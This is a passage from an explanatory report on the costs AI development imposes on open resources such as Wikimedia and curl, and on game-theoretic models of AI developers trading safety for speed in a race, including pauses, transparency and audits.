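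Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that developers will run short of human writing to train on, and compare training on a model's own output to photocopying a photocopy. Coding models have kept improving so far, so developers have evidently found other material. One likely source is their users' conversations, but these belong to the company that runs the chatbot, whereas anyone could read Stack Overflow. A small developer may therefore lose a free source of training data that a large one can replace.

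Many websites have tried to keep AI developers out. A crawler is a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, and a site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages it wants crawlers to avoid. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked these files and the terms of service of 14,000 web domains used for AI training. Between 2023 and 2024, sites put about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, fully off limits. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was 28 percent. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of the collection. These numbers are two years old, and they measure sites' requests, which crawlers may have ignored. Some sites restricted access because they had lost readers to chatbots, and others because they saw that they could sell their content.

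### The load on non-profit servers

Crawlers can burden a site even if it loses no readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, keeps copies of popular pages on servers near its readers, so those pages cost little to deliver. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which are more likely to come from a central data centre and cost much more to deliver. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of this expensive traffic. On those figures, each bot page view generated about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as each human one.

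Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used for downloading images and video had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. They attributed most of the increase to programs collecting images for AI models. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, crawlers also visit the foundation's bug tracker and the tool its programmers use to review code. Wikimedia's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure* says the foundation has about 40 engineers to keep these systems running.

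All these figures come from the foundation itself, and the traffic shares date from spring 2025. "Bots" also includes programs unrelated to AI, such as search engine crawlers, so the 65 percent covers more than AI crawling.

Much of the load is avoidable because one shared copy could serve every developer. Wikimedia offers complete downloads of its text for free, but a developer that wants the newest pages can crawl them itself and leave the foundation to pay for the traffic. This cost is an externality, and it grows with each developer that makes its own copy.

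### Bug reports and the people who check them

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. A small team maintains it. In 2019 the project began paying a "bug bounty" to people who reported security flaws, and over the next seven years it confirmed 87 flaws and paid out more than $100,000.

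AI then made reports easy to write, but they were still hard to check. A chatbot could describe a nonexistent flaw in detail, and a maintainer might need hours to rule it out. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025.

Before curl ended the bounty in January 2026, it tried milder measures, which Stenberg described in a talk covered by LWN, a news site about free software. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. The communities Ostrom studied could raise penalties for repeat offenders because they knew who the offenders were, but most people who report a flaw to curl are strangers who have never reported one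 before.

Ruby, Node and Rails, three other free software projects, saw no rise in bad reports like curl's in 2025, so the ease of generating text with AI can't be the whole explanation. Stenberg suspected that bounties attracted bad reports, but the other three projects paid them too. He didn't know why curl was affected more.

Ending the bounty brought little relief. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, reports doubled again in early 2026, but about 15 or 16 percent were now real. Maintainers of Linux, Firefox and many other projects described the same trend in a poll. Stenberg, whose wife had begun to worry about his working hours, wrote in a post collected in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

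The problem changed as reports improved, because accurate reports contribute to a public good, while false ones only waste time. AI tools led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl in less than a year, and in September 2026 an Anthropic employee used an AI scanner to find one of the worst flaws in years. Everyone who uses curl benefits from these discoveries, but the same few people still spend hours on each one. They would have a lot of work even if a filter removed every bad report.

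The maintainers then took a break from vulnerability reports, refusing them throughout July 2026 except from companies with paid support contracts, as they had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that the team recovered, caught up on other work and had no emergencies, though it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. He had thought that worried companies might buy contracts, but none did, and he concluded that they weren't worried. Free-riding could also explain this, since a company that pays nothing still gets the fixes in August.

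Machine-written code has caused fewer problems for curl than machine-written security reports. About 200 automated checks test each proposed change before a maintainer has to read it. Reviewers spend less time on bad work when a machine can reject it first. A claim about a security flaw is harder to test automatically, unless the reporter supplies a program that demonstrates the flaw.

### What the remedies do to small developers and researchers

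A site can sell its content to AI companies. OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow in 2024, which Han and colleagues mention as a sign that the archive was still valuable. Such a deal pays the site's owner, but it gives the volunteers who wrote the answers no new reason to write more unless the owner spends the money on them.

Licences also favour rich developers. A licence that cost $10 million a year would be about 0.1 percent of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in 2025, but few university groups could afford it. Shutting them out is wasteful, because copying the content leaves no less of it for others. A site could charge companies and give researchers free access, though it would then have to decide who counts as a researcher.

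Charging for crawling makes more sense where the scarce resource is server capacity. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, began testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page they request. If a page costs a hundredth of a cent to deliver and the site charges exactly that, a researcher who copies ten million pages once pays $1,000. A company that copies them every day pays $365,000 a year, which gives it a reason to copy them less often. But a site that can get a cent per page from large companies may charge everyone that price, which would raise the researcher's bill to $100,000. Wikimedia avoids this problem by keeping its content free and selling companies a faster, high-volume feed.

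Machine-readable terms such as robots.txt are easy to publish, but they bind only developers who choose to obey them. A developer that respects them ends up with less data than one that doesn't, so developers face a prisoner's dilemma unless a court or a technical barrier enforces the terms. Restrictions also don't affect copies made earlier, so established companies can keep training on data that newcomers can no longer collect. A site that blocks every crawler shuts out academics and web archives as well as AI companies, which was one of Longpre and colleagues' main worries.

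Limits on submissions protect reviewers but disadvantage honest outsiders. Without a bounty, an independent researcher has to look for flaws in curl unpaid, whereas an AI company can treat the search as advertising for its scanner. People have repeatedly suggested that curl charge a small fee per report. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments are a nuisance and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

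curl instead set 26 October 2026 as the date from which reporters must post less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help to check them. More than 90 percent of its recent reports fall into that group. Attackers will also see those flaws before there is a release that fixes them, and the project accepted that risk because its maintainers could not keep up in private.

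## Models of a race in which speed is bought with safety

An AI race rewards whoever arrives first or stays ahead, and a developer may be able to go faster by testing less. Since 2013 researchers have written several mathematical models of this trade-off. Each model starts from assumptions about what the developers want and know, and derives how much safety they would choose. Most of the numbers in these models are illustrative, so the results can show that one kind of race is more dangerous than another, but they don't predict how the real race will end.

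### Teams that each pick a safety level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model that later researchers extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and picks a safety level, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level affects the chance of disaster.

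| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ |
| μ | The highest possible capability. The larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners |
| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s |
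| e | Enmity, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster |

At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, suppose first that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both hold the same safety level s, and one considers cutting it by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, so it loses 0.005. The team benefits from the cut whenever s is above 0.5. Both teams therefore end up at 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

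When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium is for each to pick a safety level of half its capability, so a team with capability 0.8 picks 0.4 and a team with 0.2 picks 0.1. A weak team rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from its own carelessness and has less to lose by cutting safety deeply. Its cuts bring it closer to the stronger team, which then has to cut as well. The stronger team still wins every time. Its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

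If both teams' capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. The leader picks the highest safety level at which overtaking it isn't worthwhile for the other team. With capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the leader picks a safety level of 0.2, because its rival could then draw level only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the leader picks 0.8, and the chance falls to 20 percent. The gap averages one third, so the overall chance of disaster is again 67 percent.

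Armstrong and colleagues solved all three cases for any number of teams. Where the formula gives a safety level above 1, the level is set to 1.

| What teams know | Safety level in equilibrium | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ is at least en |
| Their own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
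| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the winner | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

Putting some numbers into these formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Highest capability μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
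| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The race is safer when the teams feel less enmity and when skill matters more. When skill hardly matters (μ close to zero), cutting corners on safety is almost the only way to win, and the teams take no precautions.

### Why more teams or more information can add danger

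A team's own low safety harms it only if it wins. Each of two evenly matched teams wins half the time, and each of ten wins a tenth of the time, so with ten teams the expected harm to a team from a small cut in its safety is one fifth as large. When nobody knows any team's capabilities, the expected gain from the cut stays the same, so adding teams lowers safety. When capabilities are public, adding teams also tends to narrow the gap between the first team and the second, which leaves the leader less room to be careful.

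The last two rows of the table show an exception. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams cut corners. A weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two, so adding teams makes a disaster less likely.

Information adds danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will benefit them. A team with no information has to pick one safety level for every situation, while a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, can cut safety when the temptation is greatest. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was at least as safe as knowledge in every case. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how much skill matters, as the third and fourth rows show. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that teams that keep their capabilities secret may find it harder to trust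 each other, and trust could lower enmity or help them agree to slow down.

They thought total ignorance was close to the situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That assumption fits today's frontier developers less well, since they can measure how much better each new model is than the last.

The model lets a team hate losing as much as disaster but never more. Rivals can take big risks even when they fear disaster much more than losing. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) shows this with a contest in which looser restrictions make a technology both more powerful and more likely to cause a catastrophe. Players may act this way if looser restrictions give a large enough advantage. Whenever each player settles on a single level of restriction, all of them choose the same level, so a developer that cares more about catastrophe than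 its rivals behaves no differently from them.

### Developers who copy whoever does best

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that teams calculate their best choice. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead modelled 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever has earned more, but occasionally try a strategy at random. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, shows which strategies spread. Each developer's strategy is to play safe every time, play unsafe every time, or start safe and then copy the opponent's last move.

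A safe developer needs W rounds to finish, while an unsafe one is v times as fast and needs only W/v. Whoever finishes first takes a prize B, and two developers who finish together split it. Each round also brings in a smaller amount from product sales, and safe developers pay a cost that unsafe ones avoid. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p.

Take their main example, with W = 100, B = 10,000 and v = 1.5. Two developers share sales of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds, and safety costs 1 per round. If both are safe, each averages 50 per round from the prize and 1 from sales after costs, or 51 in total. If only one is safe, the unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it, and it earns another 2.4 from sales. With p = 0.6 it keeps this only 40 percent of the time, which leaves an average of 61. These are the payoffs, rounded,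 if nobody checks for unsafe play:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 51, 51 | 1, 61 |
| **A is unsafe** | 61, 1 | 31, 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers end up with 31 although they could have had 51. Changing the risk changes the game:

| Risk p of losing everything | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
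| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

For any speed v, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), provided the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way. Han and colleagues call the middle range the dilemma zone. The part of it between about 67 and 78 percent is an assurance game, in which a developer does better by being safe if its rival is safe too. Unsafe play still spreads there, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing. Developers who trusted each other could stay safe in that range, but trust would not be enough between 33 and 67 percent.

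When more than two developers race, the dilemma zone grows and the range in which safety spreads without help disappears. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

When the risk is below 33 percent, the developers earn more on average by taking it, because they collect the prize sooner. Han and colleagues, who measure welfare by what the developers earn, conclude that forcing everyone to be safe would lower welfare in this range. At a risk of 20 percent, two unsafe developers average 62 per round, compared with 51 for two safe ones. If each disaster also cost the public 53 or more on the same scale, this advantage would disappear. Their supplementary analysis divides the damage among the developers but still omits harm to anyone else.

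In long races, developers can end up more cautious than is good for them as a group. If the prize is a million rounds away, they care mainly about what they earn along the way, and being caught matters more than being slow. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent and unsafe developers have a 50 percent chance of being caught each round, which costs them that round's sales. Two safe developers then earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones average 1.2. But each does better by being safe whatever the other does, partly because it gets the whole market whenever an unsafe rival is caught. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in such cases, which again makes sense only if outsiders aren't harmed.

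In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later had language models play a version of this game and compared their play with that of humans.

### Rivals who are unsure of each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. That makes a small cut in safety very valuable in a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and each has a performance k, which is its capability minus its safety level. The first state wins with probability

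exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If one state leads by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 88 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 percent, and the race works as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

More luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting safety then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. When neither state knows either side's capability, μ = 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the model's formula gives a 50 percent chance of disaster if the leader always wins. The chance falls as luck matters more, to 42 percent at m = 10, 31 percent at m = 5 and zero at m = 2.

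Luck also changes how information affects safety. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut their precautions if they are close. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races, so in other races public information is safer than private information. Wartime fears of a German bomb show how ignorance can push states into a race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

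Nobody has measured m for AI, so it is unclear how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for an approach that works. Frontier models are mostly improvements on earlier ones, which suggests that m is high and that publishing capabilities could be risky. But a new training method could let a weaker developer overtake a stronger one.

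They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing state may have a dangerous system too. The more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state free-rides on the other's precautions.

### Leaders, laggards and the choice to wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait to understand the technology better, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands well enough to use more safely. Deploying the more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state that has fallen behind may catch up while both wait.

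A close race can be more or less dangerous than an uneven one, depending on enmity and how far behind the laggard is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even with a reckless system, it doesn't deploy anything risky unless it catches up, so the danger rises as the gap closes. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys an unsafe system because that is its only chance of winning. The danger then falls when it catches up, since it no longer needs to take that risk. The leader may also deploy early to stop the laggard from deploying something worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, by contrast, a larger lead always makes the winner safer.

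Making a technology safer can also make disaster more likely. Suppose a state cares only about winning without a disaster. It can use a mild system that wins half the time and causes a disaster 10 percent of the time, or a powerful one that wins 80 percent of the time and causes a disaster half the time. The mild system wins without a disaster in 45 percent of cases (0.5 × 0.9) and the powerful one in 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), so the state picks the mild one. If research then cuts the powerful system's risk of disaster from 50 to 30 percent, that system succeeds in 56 percent of cases. The state switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 30 percent.

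Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Safety research can still help, because the danger falls again once the research goes far enough. In the example, cutting the powerful system's risk below 10 percent would leave everyone safer than at the start. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who are likely to be using the riskiest version already, so making that version safer reduces the danger straight away. In their model, higher enmity itself never makes the race safer.

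### How a fragmented industry moves resources toward speed

The number of competitors also matters when they have a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first but leaves less for safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

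A much cruder example shows why. Suppose n firms split a fixed industry budget equally. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the probability that its system works is the fraction of its budget spent on safety. A firm gets something only if it wins and its system works. Each firm then spends a fraction (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed, which is 33 percent with two firms, 43 percent with four and 47 percent with ten. A single firm would have no rival to beat and could spend nearly its whole budget on safety.

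Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Firms in markets below this size expect to gain from reaching AGI, while firms in larger markets keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. That can be rational for each firm, because its rivals would keep racing if it stopped alone. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

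In Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the effect of adding developers depends on where the danger comes from. If the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same however many developers there are, each developer counts a smaller part of it as its own and races harder as others join. If each new developer instead adds its own fixed hazard, each may do less research as the field grows, although the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

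### The assumptions that produce a dangerous race

Much of the danger in these models comes from assuming that the winner takes everything. In Han and colleagues' short race, a developer that is only 1 percent faster still gets the whole prize, so unsafe play spreads at any risk below about 67 percent. If the developers instead divided the prize in proportion to their speeds, this threshold at v = 1.5 would fall from 78 percent to about 45 percent. The current market is closer to sharing, since OpenAI, Anthropic and others sell competing models.

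Askell and colleagues point out that the race may have no finish line, and that the argument that very rapid progress would bring it to a definite end is speculative. Without a finish line, companies would compete to stay ahead. They would still have reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small, but losing the lead would not be final. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage to moving first can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments. Firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more similar.

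Another assumption is that safety always slows development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by exactly one unit. But some safety work, such as training on human feedback, also makes a product easier to sell. The models apply to precautions that take time and don't improve the product, such as a long test before release. Carelessness can also cause delays. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the race might take longer if unsafe behaviour were detected or the public lost trust, but their model doesn't include this effect. If such delays made careless developers slower than careful ones, there would be no reason to cut corners. If the delays only narrowed the careless developers' lead, developers would still be tempted to cut corners to win a winner-takes-all prize.

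The third assumption is that firms decide once and for all, so no firm can respond when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, note that both Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume this. Han and colleagues do include a developer that responds, by playing safe at first and then copying its opponent. This makes little difference in the short race, because the unsafe opponent gains half a step in the first round, keeps that lead to the end and takes the whole prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep watching each other and adjusting their speed, a shared danger is sometimes enough to make both hold back.

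## When a shared danger makes rivals slow down

A disaster that would ruin every AI developer gives each of them a selfish reason to be careful. Economists disagree about how much more careful it makes them. Gan is less hopeful than Fudenberg and Koh, and finds that a shared danger slows firms much less than they would want if they decided together. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it makes no difference. Their numbers are also illustrative.

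### Two firms that can change speed at any time

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its starting level plus all the progress it has made since, so a year at full speed adds one unit. A safety threshold, which stands for what safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than full speed.

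There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The hazard can grow with the leader's distance above the threshold. If the leader pauses, the hazard remains until the threshold catches up, because the systems the leader has already built are still dangerous.

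Until a disaster happens, a firm earns exp(αA − βB) per unit of time, where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

In this example, g = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2, the discount rate is 0.3, all rates are annual, and the hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold. The firms start level on the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If both pace, meaning they move at the threshold's speed, their profits grow at 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1. Discounted at 0.3, that income is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 to each firm. If both race, their profits grow at 0.2, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so the income is worth 1/(0.3 + hazard − 0.2) = 1/(0.1 + hazard).

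| Hazard per year above the threshold | Worth of joint racing | Worth of joint pacing | Which of the two strategies is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | Both |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Both |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5 | Both |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing only |

Once the hazard exceeds 0.1, the firms do worse if both race than if both pace, but that doesn't settle what each would choose for itself. The equilibria depend on two cutoffs that Fudenberg and Koh derive. For a constant hazard, these are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, or 0.1 and 0.2 here. At the lower cutoff, joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same.

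Below 0.1, no arrangement to pace for ever can last. A firm that races can always get at least the payoff it would get if both firms raced, because the worst its rival can do is race too. So if both racing pays each firm more than both pacing, each does better by breaking away.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm that slows down alone when it has a small lead, is at the threshold, and faces a rival that always races. If the firm slows to the threshold's speed, the growth rate of its profits falls by 0.2 until the rival catches up. When both firms slow down, the growth rate falls by only 0.1, because each benefits from the other slowing down. So slowing down alone is worth it only if it avoids a hazard above 0.2.

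Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Both prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever should race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until a stubborn rival catches up, then goes back to racing, and ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced all along. That is a small loss to risk for a chance of lasting restraint, but the firm gains nothing if the rival never responds.

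"Pacing only" is a narrower result than it sounds, because it compares only these two strategies. Even at a high hazard, a firm gains nothing by slowing down when it is level with a rival that always races, since the rival then takes the lead and the danger stays the same. Racing fails as an equilibrium because it also requires a firm with a lead to keep racing when easing off would be better.

Pacing doesn't always bring safety either. Under the pacing strategy, a follower catches up at full speed while the leader decides whether to wait, and the leader keeps racing if the threshold is too far behind. In the worked case with a hazard of 0.15, two firms that are level with each other but above the threshold pause only if the threshold will catch up with them within about a year. At a hazard of 0.3, they would wait up to 2.3 years. So firms that would have paced from the start may keep racing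 if they have let capability get far ahead of safety.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because developers give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 0.05 and 0.1, so at a hazard of 0.15 only pacing remains of the two equilibria. But in the model by Stafford and colleagues, safer technology could tempt a state to use a more powerful system.

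A firm in this model loses only its future profits in a disaster. The two firms race at a hazard of 0.05 per year, even though that gives a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. They would accept less danger if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

### When rivals can't see each other's progress

So far, each firm has seen its rival's speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that develop models in private and deploy them after a fixed lag. A new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. During the lag, a cheating firm can run at full speed while its rival still keeps to the threshold. The rival can never close the resulting lead, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

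Firms keep pacing here because each threatens to race forever once it finds out that its rival has cheated. This threat weakens as the lag before discovery grows. With the numbers above, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 3.1 years at a hazard of 0.15 and 1.1 years at 0.12. Below 0.1 joint pacing fails with any lag, and from 0.2 upwards it can survive any lag. The lengths in years depend entirely on the chosen rates, but cheating gets more attractive as the lag grows whenever the hazard lies between the cutoffs.

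Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. One way to do this is through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with almost as much access inside the company as an employee. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals never made the race safer, because teams chose their safety level only once and couldn't respond to a rival's restraint with their own.

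*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which a firm that stops can never restart. The paper begins with a conversation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In the model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so once both firms have stopped they can keep selling what they have. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

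If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is too slow, they may race until disaster is certain, because neither can count on the other to follow in time. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they trust each other moderately, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Somewhat faster detection can then make stopping less stable, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Very fast detection makes stopping stable again.

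*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds that the longer states pause AI development, the less time a secret advance would take and the less time rivals would have to respond, because computing power keeps growing.

### Why the danger may slow firms too little

Gan's model of the race between firms covers a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three firms chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A slower firm therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one firm wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier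 improves a firm's odds of winning it.

Two forces make the three firms go faster than would be best for them as a group. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a firm that speeds up adds to the danger for all three but counts only its own loss. The second is the contest for the prize, because a firm that alone arrives a month earlier takes some of its rivals' chances of winning, whereas nobody's odds would change if all three arrived a month earlier. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by 2.5.

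Gan measures both forces by asking how much danger another month of delay must remove before a firm accepts it. For N firms the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds (7.5 percent a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). Three racing firms therefore accept a month of delay only if it cuts the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of this, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule, one limit that binds every developer at once, only the 0.25 would remain.

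| Three firms | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row consists of assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed the 50 percent and then made the contest just strong enough to produce it. The model therefore shows what a common rule would do if firms raced this hard and the danger were this large, but it can't show that firms do race. The 0.06 percent is less of a stop than it looks, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months,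 that share is more than all the computing power the firm had at the start.

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether one removes the contest first or first makes firms count all the danger they add. Removing the contest alone closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If firms already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only the last 39 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A firm that ignores two thirds of the damage it does gives three times the weight to every private gain, including the prize. With a starting risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

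One firm's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three drops to the coordinated 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If the prize is small compared with what each firm keeps anyway, rivals respond to a little restraint by one firm by speeding up.

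### Publishing everything, and auditing without a speed limit

Gan's most surprising result is that firms would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so no firm could get ahead by hurrying. Each firm's research would also bring everyone's arrival forward and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each firm would weigh earlier arrival against danger as the whole industry does.

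This requires firms to publish all their findings immediately. A firm that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and one that keeps its best work private is competing again. The model also does not account for published findings reaching foreign rivals and anyone else who wants them. The result is not an argument for occasionally releasing an AI model's weights.

Safety audits do much less to slow development. Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so each firm still gains as much from speeding up as it did before, and in the model the race doesn't slow.

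Audits might still make the race safer. If they pushed every firm's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the firms would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, the maximum possible, because slowing down removes less danger when firms know more about safety. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the firms would cancel roughly 26 to 34 percent of the gain by racing faster.

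The finding about audits follows almost directly from the assumption that audits affect only safety work. An auditor who could delay a release would also limit speed. The accord sets no penalties, so it isn't clear where an auditor would get that power, but a law could grant it.

### Where Gan's numbers stop working

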